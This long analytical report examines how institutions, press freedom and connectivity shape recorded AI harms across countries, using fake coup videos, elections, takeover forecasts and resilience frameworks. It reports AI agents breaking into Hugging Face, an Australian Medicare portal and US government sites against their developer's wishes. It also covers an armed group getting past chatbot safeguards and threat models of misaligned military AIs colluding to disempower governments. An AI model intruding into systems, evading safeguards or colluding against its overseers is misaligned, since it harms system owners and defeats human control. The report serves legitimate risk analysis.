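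Mandatory reporting would help, but few jurisdictions have it. The European Union and California have reporting rules for some serious AI incidents, and New York's take effect in 2027. According to Mengesha and colleagues, no other jurisdiction required AI-specific incident reports as of May 2026. None of the three sets of rules requires authorities to publish the reports they receive.

### How many people use AI

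A country where few people use AI has fewer chances to be harmed by it, so a fair comparison needs to count harms per user. If the first country in the example has 10 million AI users and the second has 2 million, the first has five harms per million users and the second has 50.

Microsoft has the broadest estimates of AI use, covering 147 economies. It uses anonymised data from its own products, adjusted for differences in access to devices, to estimate the share of working-age people who use AI (Misra, Wang and colleagues, *Measuring AI Diffusion*, 2025).

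| Place | Share of working-age people using generative AI | Period |
|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | 70.1% | Early 2026 |
| Norway | 46.4% | Late 2025 |
| France | 44% | Late 2025 |
| United States | 31.3% | Early 2026 |
| Global North | 27.5% | Early 2026 |
| Global South | 15.4% | Early 2026 |

The figures for early 2026 come from Microsoft (2026), and those for late 2025 come from an earlier edition of the same report, Microsoft (2026). Richer countries generally use AI more, and the gap between North and South is widening. The estimates are least certain for Russia, Iran and parts of China, according to Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026). These countries also have some of the lowest press freedom, so estimates of AI use, the denominator for any rate of harm, are least reliable in the same places as the counts of harms.

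Use of a single product can be even more uneven. Anthropic calculated that use of its Claude chatbot, relative to the level expected from each country's working-age population, was 4.6 times as high in Singapore and 0.2 times as high in Nigeria, a 23-fold difference per person.

A rough calculation shows how much of the American lead in recorded harms the level of use can explain. About 4% of the world's people live in the United States, and they use AI at nearly twice the average rate, which makes them perhaps 8% of all users. AIAAIC placed 47% of its incidents there. That leaves a factor of about six for better reporting, for systems such as robotaxis and hiring software that Microsoft's figures don't cover, and for any real difference in how often AI harms its users. (The incident data are also about two years older than the data on use.)

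The United Arab Emirates would be a good place to test whether limits on publishing keep AI harms out of the databases. AI use there is more than twice the American rate, but journalists and internet users have little freedom to publish. If the databases contained few Emirati cases, low exposure to AI would be an unlikely explanation.

Rates of some AI harms should be calculated per person exposed rather than per AI user. A forged video, for example, can deceive anyone who watches it, whether or not they use AI.

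### Four stories about coups

Raw counts are hard to interpret, so comparing cases of the same type makes more sense. False or suspect videos about who holds power have appeared in countries with very different institutions. The table's data on reach and timing come from CJID's *Inside the Coup that Never Happened* and Fact-check Ghana for Côte d'Ivoire, and from News Central and Misbar (2025) for France.

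| Case | Reach | Correction | Known effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gabon, January 2019 | National broadcast | Later forensic tests found no proof of forgery | Soldiers cited the video in a failed coup |
| Côte d'Ivoire, May 2025 | Over 6 million views for one account's posts | Official denial within about three days | Anxiety, but no known unrest |
| Burkina Faso, since 2025 | No reliable total | A foreign fact-checker | Unknown |
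| France, December 2025 | Over 12 million views for one video | Removal after more than a week | Alarm abroad |

President Ali Bongo of Gabon had a stroke in October 2018 and was out of public view until state television broadcast his New Year's address. He looked stiff and strange, and some opponents called the video a deepfake, a realistic forgery made with AI. A week later soldiers took over the state radio station and said the address had added to their doubts about Bongo's ability to govern. Loyal forces defeated them within hours.

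The case with the gravest consequences may not have involved AI, since forensic tests found no proof that the video was forged. The government had said little about the president's health, and no news organisation could both investigate it and be widely believed. Under those conditions, a genuine video could do as much damage as a fake. The deepfake theory may also have made no difference, because the president was visibly unwell in the address, and that alone might have been enough to make the soldiers act.

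The rumours about Côte d'Ivoire began around 19 May 2025. The Star (2025), reprinting a BBC report, describes AI-generated and presenter-led videos with millions of views on YouTube. But much of the material was old or unrelated footage. Dubawa, a West African fact-checking project, traced one clip of the president's supposed capture to the arrest of his predecessor, Laurent Gbagbo, in 2011. In *Ivory Coast on fire*, Dubawa found another account mixing unrelated videos with AI-generated images. The story would very likely have spread without AI, since footage of Gbagbo's arrest was already available.

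The government could easily rebut the rumour. BusinessDay reports that President Alassane Ouattara chaired a cabinet meeting on the Wednesday of that week and that his office published photographs. The cybersecurity agency formally denied the story on 22 May, but new false videos kept appearing. Corrections have little effect on people who hope a story is true, and many users had welcomed the supposed coup. One man who had spread the story said in the BBC's *Why 'pan-Africanist' influencers pushed rumours of a coup* that he prayed for a real one.

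Fact-checkers in neighbouring countries did several of the checks, since they could phone journalists in Abidjan and publish what they heard. Press freedom abroad therefore helped protect Côte d'Ivoire, which the country's own press ranking would not reflect.

Videos about Burkina Faso usually praise its ruler, Captain Ibrahim Traoré, who took power in a coup in 2022. *Footage showing Burkina Faso leader is likely deepfake*, by the British organisation Full Fact, examined a speech in which Traoré gets his own age wrong. The account behind it had made many similar videos and labelled this one as synthetic entertainment. In the French and Ivorian cases, the government wanted the public to know the video was false. Traoré's government has no such reason to expose these videos because it benefits from them, and it has suspended foreign broadcasters that criticised it. If the videos help to keep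 a military ruler popular, there may never be a single event that an incident database could record.

The French video looked like a news broadcast about an officer seizing power during a farming crisis, according to heise online's *Fake news about coup*. A similar clip had drawn 3 million views earlier that month. Misbar reports that the video was still online three days after President Macron first heard of it, with only a small label saying it might have been digitally altered. One African president took it seriously enough to contact Macron, according to a *Le Figaro* headline in the OECD entry on the case.

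France has stronger institutions and a freer press than Côte d'Ivoire, but the fake video stayed up for longer than the Ivorian authorities took to issue a denial. The two times aren't directly comparable, because one is for a removal and the other for a denial. Still, Meta caused the delay in France, and good French courts and newspapers did little to shorten it. French institutions and media mattered because anyone there who wondered about the video could turn on the radio and hear that nothing had happened.

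The people best documented as believing the French video were abroad, and one woman in Abidjan first heard of the Ivorian "coup" from worried friends overseas. People in a capital can look outside to check whether a coup is happening, but officers at a distant base can't, and their beliefs would decide the outcome of a real coup. None of these reports measured what such officers believed.

### Elections in Slovakia, Romania and the United States

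Two days before Slovakia's parliamentary election in September 2023, a recording spread on Facebook and Telegram in which the leader of the liberal party Progressive Slovakia seemed to talk to a journalist about buying votes. Both immediately said it was fake. Its total reach is hard to establish. To give voters time to think, Slovak law bars campaigning and restricts election coverage in the last 48 hours before a vote, which also made it harder to answer the recording.

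The party came second, about five percentage points behind the winner (roughly 23% to 18%). Altman (2026), in *The AI Democracy Dilemma*, nevertheless writes that the recording potentially swayed a "razor-thin contest". To have changed the result, the recording would have had to move one voter in 40 from one party to the other, or keep even more liberal supporters at home. That isn't impossible, but no evidence shows that it happened.

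Romania's presidential election is an even weaker example of AI manipulation, though people often cite it as one. Călin Georgescu, a far-right candidate who had been well behind in most polls, won the first round in November 2024. Intelligence documents that the government declassified ten days later described some 25,000 coordinated TikTok accounts and payments to influencers. The Constitutional Court cancelled the election on 6 December, two days before the runoff, and a centrist won the repeat in May 2025.

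TikTok's recommendation system, a form of AI, may well have amplified the campaign, but little of what the documents describe required AI-generated text or video. Romanian reporters later found that a mainstream party had paid for part of the online campaign that ended up helping Georgescu. The finding complicates the official account of foreign interference, and it might never have come out in a country with a captive press.

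The case is hard to interpret as evidence about institutions. The court acted within two weeks of the vote and had enough authority for its decision to be obeyed. But it also cancelled an election on disputed evidence, which is a serious loss for a democracy. A weaker court might have let the result stand, and one controlled by the government might have used the same reasoning to protect it.

In the United States, some recorded cases come from politicians themselves. Atherton describes a racist, apparently AI-generated video depicting Barack and Michelle Obama as apes, which President Trump reportedly posted in February 2026. Atherton's later roundup includes a former New York City Council candidate who allegedly used AI to create fake endorsements and news reports. The effect on voters is as hard to establish as in Slovakia.

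AI-made advertising in the November 2026 US midterm elections is even harder to compare with the other cases, because an advertisement may contain no false claim to correct, and therefore no correction time to measure. Americans can still study this advertising because campaigns must disclose much of their spending and researchers are free to publish their findings. In a country without those rules, a ruling party could pay for large numbers of AI videos without leaving any record.

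### Harms that began with the most capable AI

Forged videos can come from anywhere; a Burkinabe teenager made the French one. Harms caused by AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own, have so far been reported mainly in rich, connected countries.

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform many developers use to share AI models. According to Görgen, OpenAI employees had warned months earlier that the company wasn't monitoring new models closely enough during testing, and managers had replied that the tests had to keep to the release schedule. OpenAI admitted another intrusion on 20 September, weeks after it had announced new safeguards.

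Another OpenAI agent had got into a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, in June. OpenAI learnt of this in August and told the government on 10 September, through a public mailbox. Days later it published a list of its incidents that omitted this one. Its agents had also accessed websites of the US Department of Commerce and the Securities and Exchange Commission in the middle of the year. OpenAI hadn't noticed these intrusions, which were found by Transluce, an independent laboratory.

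These breaches occurred where they did because systems there were exposed to OpenAI's agents. OpenAI develops and tests the agents in the United States, but they can reach whatever is online. Australia's courts and newspapers are among the better ones in the world, but they couldn't react to a breach they didn't know about, so the most important check for Australia was inside a foreign company.

Strong institutions made a difference after the facts became public. Australia's prime minister announced a new AI safety regulator that would require companies to report incidents quickly and could penalise them. A legal advocacy group sued OpenAI under California's anti-hacking law. On 16 November the state of California also sued, alleging that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the *Los Angeles Times* reported. Neither case has established liability yet.

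Most countries have much less leverage. If an AI agent had entered a health ministry's website in a small, poor country, the ministry might never have found out, and an American company might not have answered its complaint. Differences in reporting therefore also partly explain why rich countries dominate the known cases.

Advanced AI can also do harm first in places with weak states. Iradukunda cites a July 2026 report that Boko Haram, an armed group active around Lake Chad, had used six widely available chatbots to help plan attacks and work on weapons, after getting past their safeguards. The group survives there because governments don't fully control the region. Iradukunda also points to research showing that AI models respond less safely in languages with little training text, including many spoken in Africa. In both cases, the risk per user may be higher where AI use is low.

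### Do weak institutions attract harm, hide it or worsen it?

The evidence is clearest that a society's institutions, press and connectivity can keep AI harms from being recorded. Kosovo went from having few recorded incidents to having many because one editor searched for them, and estimates of AI use are poorest where press freedom is lowest. The size of the effect is unknown, but it almost certainly lowers the number of recorded harms. A low count from a country with a controlled press is therefore weak evidence that few harms have occurred there.

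The evidence that weak institutions attract harm is mixed. A false report of a coup is more believable in West Africa, which has had several real ones since 2020, and Boko Haram needs territory that the state doesn't hold. But the French video also succeeded for its maker, and the United States has had political fakes too. Scammers and influencers go where they can find money or an audience, which often means rich countries. Some other attackers, such as officers planning a coup, would have more reason to look for a weak state.

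Whether weak institutions make harm worse is the most important of these questions for a threat model, but the cases provide the least evidence on it. Gabon is the only case in which a suspect video came shortly before an attempt to seize power, and France is the clearest case in which a fake with a huge audience changed nothing. One would expect this contrast if institutions and a trusted press limit the damage, but it rests on only two cases, and the Gabon video was probably real. Côte d'Ivoire, which has weaker institutions than France, also had no known unrest after false claims of a coup there.

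Selection bias is also a problem, because reporters wrote about these cases for their drama. Fakes that nobody believed attract less coverage, and so may fakes that worked so well that nobody exposed them. A better test would choose the cases in advance. Researchers could search the local press in matched pairs of countries for the same number of hours, as Atherton did for Kosovo alone. They could then record how long each fake circulated before a locally trusted source contradicted it.

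### From incidents to catastrophes

None of these events gave a small group lasting control over a state. They are not small versions of such a takeover, and a high number of incidents doesn't show that a country is closer to one. Seismologists can estimate the rate of large earthquakes from the rate of small ones because the two follow a known statistical pattern, but no one has found such a pattern for AI.

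The databases aren't much help in judging severity either. AIM counts the French coup video as one incident, the same as when Claude deleted a law professor's lecture notes, which he later recovered.

Some pathways to catastrophe would leave few records until it was too late. A hidden loyalty in a military AI system harms nobody until someone uses it. Slow harms can also go unrecorded. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, notes that subtle persuasion and growing dependence rarely produce a reportable event. A society could gradually hand over its government to AI with very few recorded incidents along the way.

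The OpenAI breaches are closer to the catastrophic cases than the forged videos are, because AI systems acted against their developer's wishes and the developer took weeks or longer to find out. The affected country's institutions also had the least influence on what happened in these cases. For harms of this kind, the quality of monitoring inside a few American companies probably matters more than anything Australia could have done beforehand.

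## Expert estimates and country assessments

No country has yet lost its government to a small group using AI, so any estimate of how likely this is has to rely on judgement. Some forecasters list the routes by which a few people could take control and guess a probability for each. Other researchers use indicators to judge how well a country would withstand AI-assisted attacks. Researchers have rarely combined the two approaches so far, because the forecasts concern the whole world and the country indicators don't yet cover takeovers.

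### Routes to control by fewer than 25 people

The forecaster nonplus (2026) estimates in *Paths to extreme power concentration* that there is about a 23% chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future. Forethought, which also published *AI-Enabled Coups*, published the essay in its newsletter on 26 November.

The estimate assumes that superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) arrives this century and that somebody solves the alignment problem, so that AI systems reliably do what the people controlling them intend. The figure is lower for a reader who doubts either assumption. With an 80% chance of superintelligence and a 50% chance of solved alignment, for example, the probability of reaching this outcome through obedient AI is 0.8 × 0.5 × 23%, or about 9%.

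Assuming alignment also leaves out catastrophes in which no human wins. In one that Cotra describes, the AI systems running the American and Chinese militaries are both misaligned, and they cooperate to disempower both governments even though their goals differ. By that point, either country's courts and newspapers would hardly matter.

Most of the 23% comes from routes that involve a head of government. The two largest routes are an autocracy pulling ahead of the democracies in AI and a democracy's leader joining forces with a top AI company. Routes that involve only a company's leader add up to about 8%. Institutions affect each of these routes differently.

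An autocracy's ruler already faces few checks at home, so the outcome depends mostly on whether democracies can keep an autocracy from taking the lead in AI. That depends on chips, money, alliances and secrecy, which none of the three resilience factors measures. Strong institutions could even put a democracy at a disadvantage by slowing it down, though they might also make it a more attractive place to build AI.

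Domestic checks should matter most when an elected leader allies with an AI company, since legislators, judges, officials and the company's own staff could all object. But reporters would depend on leaks, because a president and a chief executive who were working together would both prefer silence. In the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, by contrast, each side had a reason to publicise what the other was doing.

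The main reason nonplus gives for the low 8% risk from a company acting alone is that the company's own government would probably notice its growing power and could step in. This protection comes from state capacity, meaning a government's ability to carry out its decisions, and not from limits on the government. The two can conflict. If new emergency powers over AI companies cut the company-only risk from 8% to 4% but made an alliance between the president and a company five percentage points more likely, the total risk would rise from 23% to 24%.

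Cotra argues that a company could quickly pull far ahead. This is a reason to doubt the 8%, because the government might see the danger but no longer be able to stop it. A single figure may not show how much the risk depends on speed. If the company-only risk were 3% when the government has time to react and 20% when it doesn't, and there were a 30% chance that it doesn't, the average would be about 8%. Someone who expects very fast progress should then use a number closer to 20%.

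Speed could also weaken the checks on a head of government. Qureshi introduces an interview with Rose Hadshar, who co-wrote *AI-Enabled Coups* and doubts that checks and balances, which evolved over centuries to work at human speed, will carry over to AI. Hadshar thinks extreme power concentration could happen without a coup or any dramatic end to democracy, since elections might continue but stop mattering.

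### How far to trust the forecast

The ranges around these figures are wide. According to nonplus, the figures combine gut estimates with a simple model whose inputs are more detailed gut estimates. Breaking a guess into steps can expose inconsistencies, but it also makes the result very sensitive to the guess for each step. If each of a route's five steps has a 60% chance of going the plotters' way, the route has a 7.8% chance of success. At 70% per step, it has a 16.8% chance. Few people could confidently say whether their gut feeling about a step was 60% or 70%.

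The field is also small. The post *extreme power concentration a map and research directions* names Forethought, Formation Research and EuroSafeAI as the organisations doing most of the work on the subject. Forecasters in this field probably read the same papers and share many assumptions, so agreement among them would be weaker evidence than it appeared.

Estimates of related outcomes are far apart. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, put the probability of "doom" by 2100 at 70–80% in an August 2025 interview that Wilbin summarises. Duvenaud meant the destruction of much of what humanity values, which could happen even if AI systems faithfully followed their operators' goals and no small group was in charge. The two figures measure different outcomes, so they don't contradict each other and can't be added or averaged. A government would prepare for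 a rather different world depending on which figure it planned around.

For most countries, the forecast is hard to convert into a national one. It concerns a single global event, someone taking control of humanity's future, and Norway's courts can do little to change its probability. A general who used AI to seize Guinea-Bissau and held it for forty years would not count towards the 23%. A threat model for Guinea-Bissau therefore needs separate probabilities for a takeover of the world and a takeover of the country, and only the second depends much on local conditions.

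Conditions in the frontier states do matter to the forecast, which sorts its routes partly by whether a leader governs a democracy or an autocracy. If the American score on the Liberal Democracy Index kept falling, the two largest routes would become harder to distinguish, and an American lead in AI would be less reassuring.

### Adapting the society as well as the model

Country assessments start from a different concern, that safeguards built into AI models will not hold. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) argues that as training gets cheaper, more people will be able to run capable systems without safeguards. Limits on what models can do will then become less effective, and societies will need to adapt so that the same capability does less damage.

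Bernardi and colleagues trace a causal chain from the development of an AI system, through its use, to the resulting harm. They sort interventions in this chain into those that avoid the harmful use, those that defend against it once it happens, and those that remedy the damage afterwards. Election manipulation is one of their worked examples.

For a fake coup video, resilience factors can be sorted under the framework into avoidance, defence and remedy. A law that lets the police find the maker helps to avoid the harm. A trusted radio station that the public can turn on is a defence. A court that can order a new vote after a fraudulent one provides a remedy, though the remedy can itself do harm, as in the Romanian case. A country might be good at one of these and poor at the others, and a single "resilience" rating would hide the difference.

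### The Societal Capacity Assessment Framework

Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues (2025) make this idea measurable in *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework*. They observe that pre-release tests of an AI model have limited power to predict harm, because harm also depends on where and how people use the model. Their framework, SCAF, draws on methods for judging how well communities cope with natural disasters, and sorts indicators into three groups.

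- Vulnerability is the set of background conditions that make a society more susceptible to a risk, such as poor public health or heavy reliance on digital services.
- Coping capacity is what a society can use straight after a shock, such as emergency services and stocks of medicine.
- Adaptive capacity covers policies that reduce the risk or its effects over the longer term, such as training more security specialists or screening orders for synthetic DNA.

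"Vulnerability" is broader here than in the formula of hazard, vulnerability and exposure, because it includes how much of the society an attack can reach. Gandhi and colleagues admit that vulnerability overlaps with coping capacity. They considered defining vulnerability as the harm that would occur if nobody responded, which would have separated the two, but decided this would be too hard to measure.

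They developed indicators for cyberattacks and for chemical and biological attacks. Two of the three resilience factors, institutions and connectivity, appear in some form. State capacity and democracy count towards vulnerability for both kinds of attack, and the share of people online counts as a vulnerability to cyberattack. Press freedom has no indicator of its own.

To see how the framework would work in practice, they tried it on Australia, using public data.

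| What they measured | Australia | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Share of people online | 97.1% | None given |
| Businesses with ten or more employees reporting cyber incidents | 30.5% | OECD average of 19.5% |
| Government bodies meeting required cybersecurity practices, 2024 | 15% | None given |
| ITU cybersecurity index, 2024 | Top tier | Other countries |
| Hospital beds per 1,000 people | 2.5 | OECD average of 4.6 |
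| Surveillance and reporting of disease | 82.2% | Second in the world |

Australia is in the top tier of an international cybersecurity index, yet only 15% of its government bodies met the required standard. Both can be accurate, since an index that scores countries on national strategies and response centres may not measure whether departments follow the rules. But developers would reach opposite conclusions depending on which one they looked at.

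The bigger difficulty was that Gandhi and colleagues had no baseline. They hadn't defined adequate resilience or collected the same data for other countries, so they could list things Australia might improve, such as its medical stockpiles and government cybersecurity, but couldn't say whether the country was resilient enough. They didn't attempt an overall score.

Many of the sources were themselves rankings, which can't supply the missing baseline. Australia would keep its place in a ranking even if a new AI model made every country's defences inadequate. Some of the evidence was also thin. The evidence on training for chemical and biological emergencies was a survey in which two of six Queensland hospitals had run an exercise in the past year, and the evidence on a national response plan was a B minus grade from Claude.

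The OpenAI agent's breach of Medicare in June 2026 shows that a finished assessment would also need to cover how quickly a foreign company would notice what its agent had done and tell the government. None of the indicators covered this, although the 15% figure was at least a warning that government systems might be easy to enter.

### Indicators for manipulation and power concentration

Gandhi and colleagues chose cyber, chemical and biological attacks because AI developers already had thresholds for them, and say future versions should cover more. They considered loss of control over AI but found the definitions were not yet good enough. Manipulation and power concentration would need their own indicators. The following sketch keeps SCAF's three groups and draws on the evidence about censorship, coups and persuasion.

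| | AI-enabled manipulation | Power concentration |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | State media's share of web text in the main language; share of people with only one chatbot to choose from | Share of police and military work that AI does; number of people who would have to cooperate with an illegal order |
| Coping capacity | Hours before a trusted source contradicts a fake; number of independent internet gateways | Days before a court can suspend an order; whether parliament can meet against the executive's wishes |
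| Adaptive capacity | Researchers' right to test chatbots and publish the results | Laws on what military AI must refuse; inspectors with access to its training data |

A manipulation index would have to reverse the sign of some indicators. SCAF counts Australia's 97.1% internet access as a weakness, which makes sense for cyberattacks. But connectivity can help or harm when a broadcast is forged, so the index would need to combine the number of internet users with measures of who controls the network and what people can read there.

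The amount of AI a government has would also be a poor indicator on its own. Stead and Hobbs use the term "asymmetric advantage" for cases where an actor gains power by combining AI with something else, as when a government adds it to an existing security apparatus. Two governments could buy the same software and pose very different dangers because only one has a large secret police force.

National indicators would also miss part of the supply chain. Stead and Hobbs say that TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes around 90% of the world's most advanced semiconductors. Taiwan is not a frontier state, but whoever controlled it would strongly influence who could build advanced AI. Assessments of distant countries should therefore include Taiwan's ability to resist coercion.

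Collecting the data would be the hardest part. SCAF allows for questionnaires that local officials fill in, which is reasonable for counting hospital beds. For power concentration, the questionnaire would go to the people whose power it was meant to check, and governments keep the automation of their armed forces secret. Outside experts could fill some of the gaps, as they do for V-Dem, but the loyalties of a military AI system are much harder for them to judge than the independence of a court.

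### Why averages mislead

If someone collected all this and scored each country from 0 to 10 on institutions, press and connectivity, Country A might score 9, 3 and 6, and Country B 3, 9 and 6. Both average 6, so a league table based on the average would rank them equally.

A and B face different risks. In A, judges and officers would probably resist an illegal order, but the government or a rich owner could fill a captive press with AI-made propaganda and win an election on false claims. In B, reporters would expose a takeover within hours, but nobody would have the power to stop it.

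A rough model illustrates the difference. It assumes that an executive coup depends only on institutions and a manipulated election only on the press, and that an attempt succeeds with a probability of 1 minus one-tenth of the relevant score. Country C, which scores 6 on everything, is a comparison case.

| Country | Average score | Executive coup succeeds | Manipulated election succeeds | An attack that must beat both defences succeeds |
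|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (9, 3, 6) | 6 | 10% | 70% | 7% |
| B (3, 9, 6) | 6 | 70% | 10% | 7% |
| C (6, 6, 6) | 6 | 40% | 40% | 16% |

An attacker who can choose the easier route has a 70% chance of succeeding in A and in B, but only 40% in C. Raising A's press score from 3 to 4 would cut that risk to 60%, while raising its institutions score from 9 to 10 would leave it at 70%, even though both reforms raise A's average score by the same amount.

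Strengthening a country's weakest factor is not always the best choice. In the last column, an attacker has to deceive the public and also get past the courts, so one very strong defence protects a country better than two mediocre ones, and the balanced country C is the most exposed.

A cleverer formula doesn't solve the problem. A geometric mean, which penalises uneven scores, gives 5.5 for A and B and 6 for C. This is an improvement if the attacker can choose the easier route, but it makes the score less accurate if the attacker must beat both defences, and it still can't distinguish A from B. Any single score depends on an assumption about which attack is coming. An assessor would do better to publish a separate judgement for each pathway, along with the factors behind it.

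### Scoring companies as well as countries

Australia's experience with OpenAI suggests that some of a country's resilience lies inside companies. *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (Simons, Saeri and colleagues, August 2026) adapts SCAF to measure what a company adds to a society's resilience or takes away from it. It focuses on companies that deploy AI agents, whether or not they train the underlying models, and tries the method on Microsoft's public documents.

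The three groups have new meanings when applied to companies. A company increases vulnerability when its products are widely used, especially if hospitals or power grids depend on them. It increases coping capacity by giving customers monitoring tools and help during a failure. It increases adaptive capacity by, for example, limiting the use of its products in critical areas, attacking its own systems to find flaws, and telling others what went wrong.

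Part of Simons and colleagues' threat model resembles the argument about coups. They point out that people who work together bring different knowledge and personalities, and that the resulting friction helps them notice problems and change course. A swarm of AI agents may lack that friction and carry a bad project through. They mean careless or well-meaning projects as much as malicious ones, so an organisation could lose this protection even if nobody is plotting anything.

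Public documents are better evidence of what a company has promised than of what it does. A company-level score would be more useful if it included things outsiders could check, such as how long the company took to report past incidents.

The company and country versions of the framework would also need to be combined, because the same product adds more vulnerability where it has no rivals. If a company has identical policies in two countries, but its chatbot has 20% of users in one and 95% in the other, a hidden bias in the chatbot's answers is a nuisance in the first country and could decide an election in the second.

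### Rules and company policies

Current rules mostly concern what a model can do and only occasionally where people will use it. The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), a voluntary guide to complying with the EU's AI law, comes closest to a rule on AI-enabled manipulation. Its list of four risks that developers of the most capable models should always assess includes harmful manipulation but not power concentration. The other three are cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

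The code does account for some social conditions. Its description of manipulation addresses exposure by referring to large populations and to people who make high-stakes decisions. It also tells developers to consider factors such as the number of users and the vulnerability of particular groups. But it treats the EU as one market, although courts and newspapers differ a good deal among its 27 members, and it gives companies little reason to ask whether a model would do more harm in Niger.

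Companies' safety frameworks generally set capability thresholds. A model that crosses one needs stronger safeguards wherever people use it, so in effect the same threat model applies to every country. In 2025 Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation, while OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks its framework tracks and left it to other policies. Gandhi and colleagues note that Microsoft and Google DeepMind both acknowledge that harm depends on social conditions as well as on the technology. This falls short of setting a different threshold for a country with a captive press.

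Gandhi and colleagues suggest that a company could give lower priority to a model with some offensive skill in countries with good defences against cyberattack. Where defences are poor, the company could test the model more thoroughly before release or make it refuse more requests.

Making a model stricter with users in weak states and more permissive with users in strong ones would work only if attackers and victims lived in the same place. The teenager who made the French coup video was in Burkina Faso, and anyone can hide their location with cheap software. Such a model would restrict ordinary people in Burkina Faso while leaving someone in London free to attack a hospital in Ouagadougou. Safeguards would have to depend on who the likely victims are, which a company usually can't tell from a request.

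The second *International AI Safety Report* discusses resilience as a separate subject at the end of its chapter on risk management. Simons and colleagues highlight its argument that the benefits of resilience spread so widely that no single company or agency has enough reason to pay for it. For example, a newspaper that exposes a forged broadcast protects millions of people who never bought a copy. Without public money or legal duties, even rich countries will probably have too little of this protection, and poor ones much less.

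### Countries that can't adapt in time

Conditioning could be misused to justify harm in countries with weaker defences. A company might decide that the United States and Europe are now resilient enough for it to release a more dangerous model. But once the model is widely available, people will use it in countries whose hospitals, power grids and police have no comparable defences.

Poor countries can't simply copy other countries' defences, because many depend on things that take decades to build, such as a civil service with enough technical staff or a public that trusts official warnings. An attack on a power grid does more damage where few engineers can repair it. A new government in a country recovering from civil war might face AI-made propaganda in dozens of languages and have no contacts at the companies that could remove it. The government might respond with force and end up resembling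 the regime it replaced.

Some defences work in very different countries. Airports around the world adopted similar security checks after the attacks of September 2001, and a software patch works as well in Niamey as in Oslo if somebody installs it. Governments can also buy protection from foreign companies, which might reduce the immediate danger but would make them dependent on those companies. That dependence is a step towards the concentration of power that the country should worry about.

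The people most at risk also have little say in these decisions. When the White House and the largest AI companies agreed on voluntary controls in September 2026, Görgen described Global South governments as watching from the sidelines. Simons and colleagues mention a related complaint that talk of "resilience" can shift responsibility from those who build a technology to those who have to adjust to it.

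Places where hardly anyone has the skills to misuse a model may be an exception. Such a region could be extremely easy to attack and still suffer few attacks from within. SCAF reflects this oddly, because it counts local expertise in chemical and biological weapons as a vulnerability but local expertise in cybersecurity as a defence. A country with few scientists and few programmers would therefore look safer on the weapons measure and more exposed on the cybersecurity one.

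This exception probably won't last, because supplying missing skills is much of what AI does. Boko Haram's reported use of ordinary chatbots is an early example. A lack of local skill also doesn't protect a country from attackers abroad. A company that relied on the exception would need evidence that each version of its model gives no substantial help to unskilled attackers.
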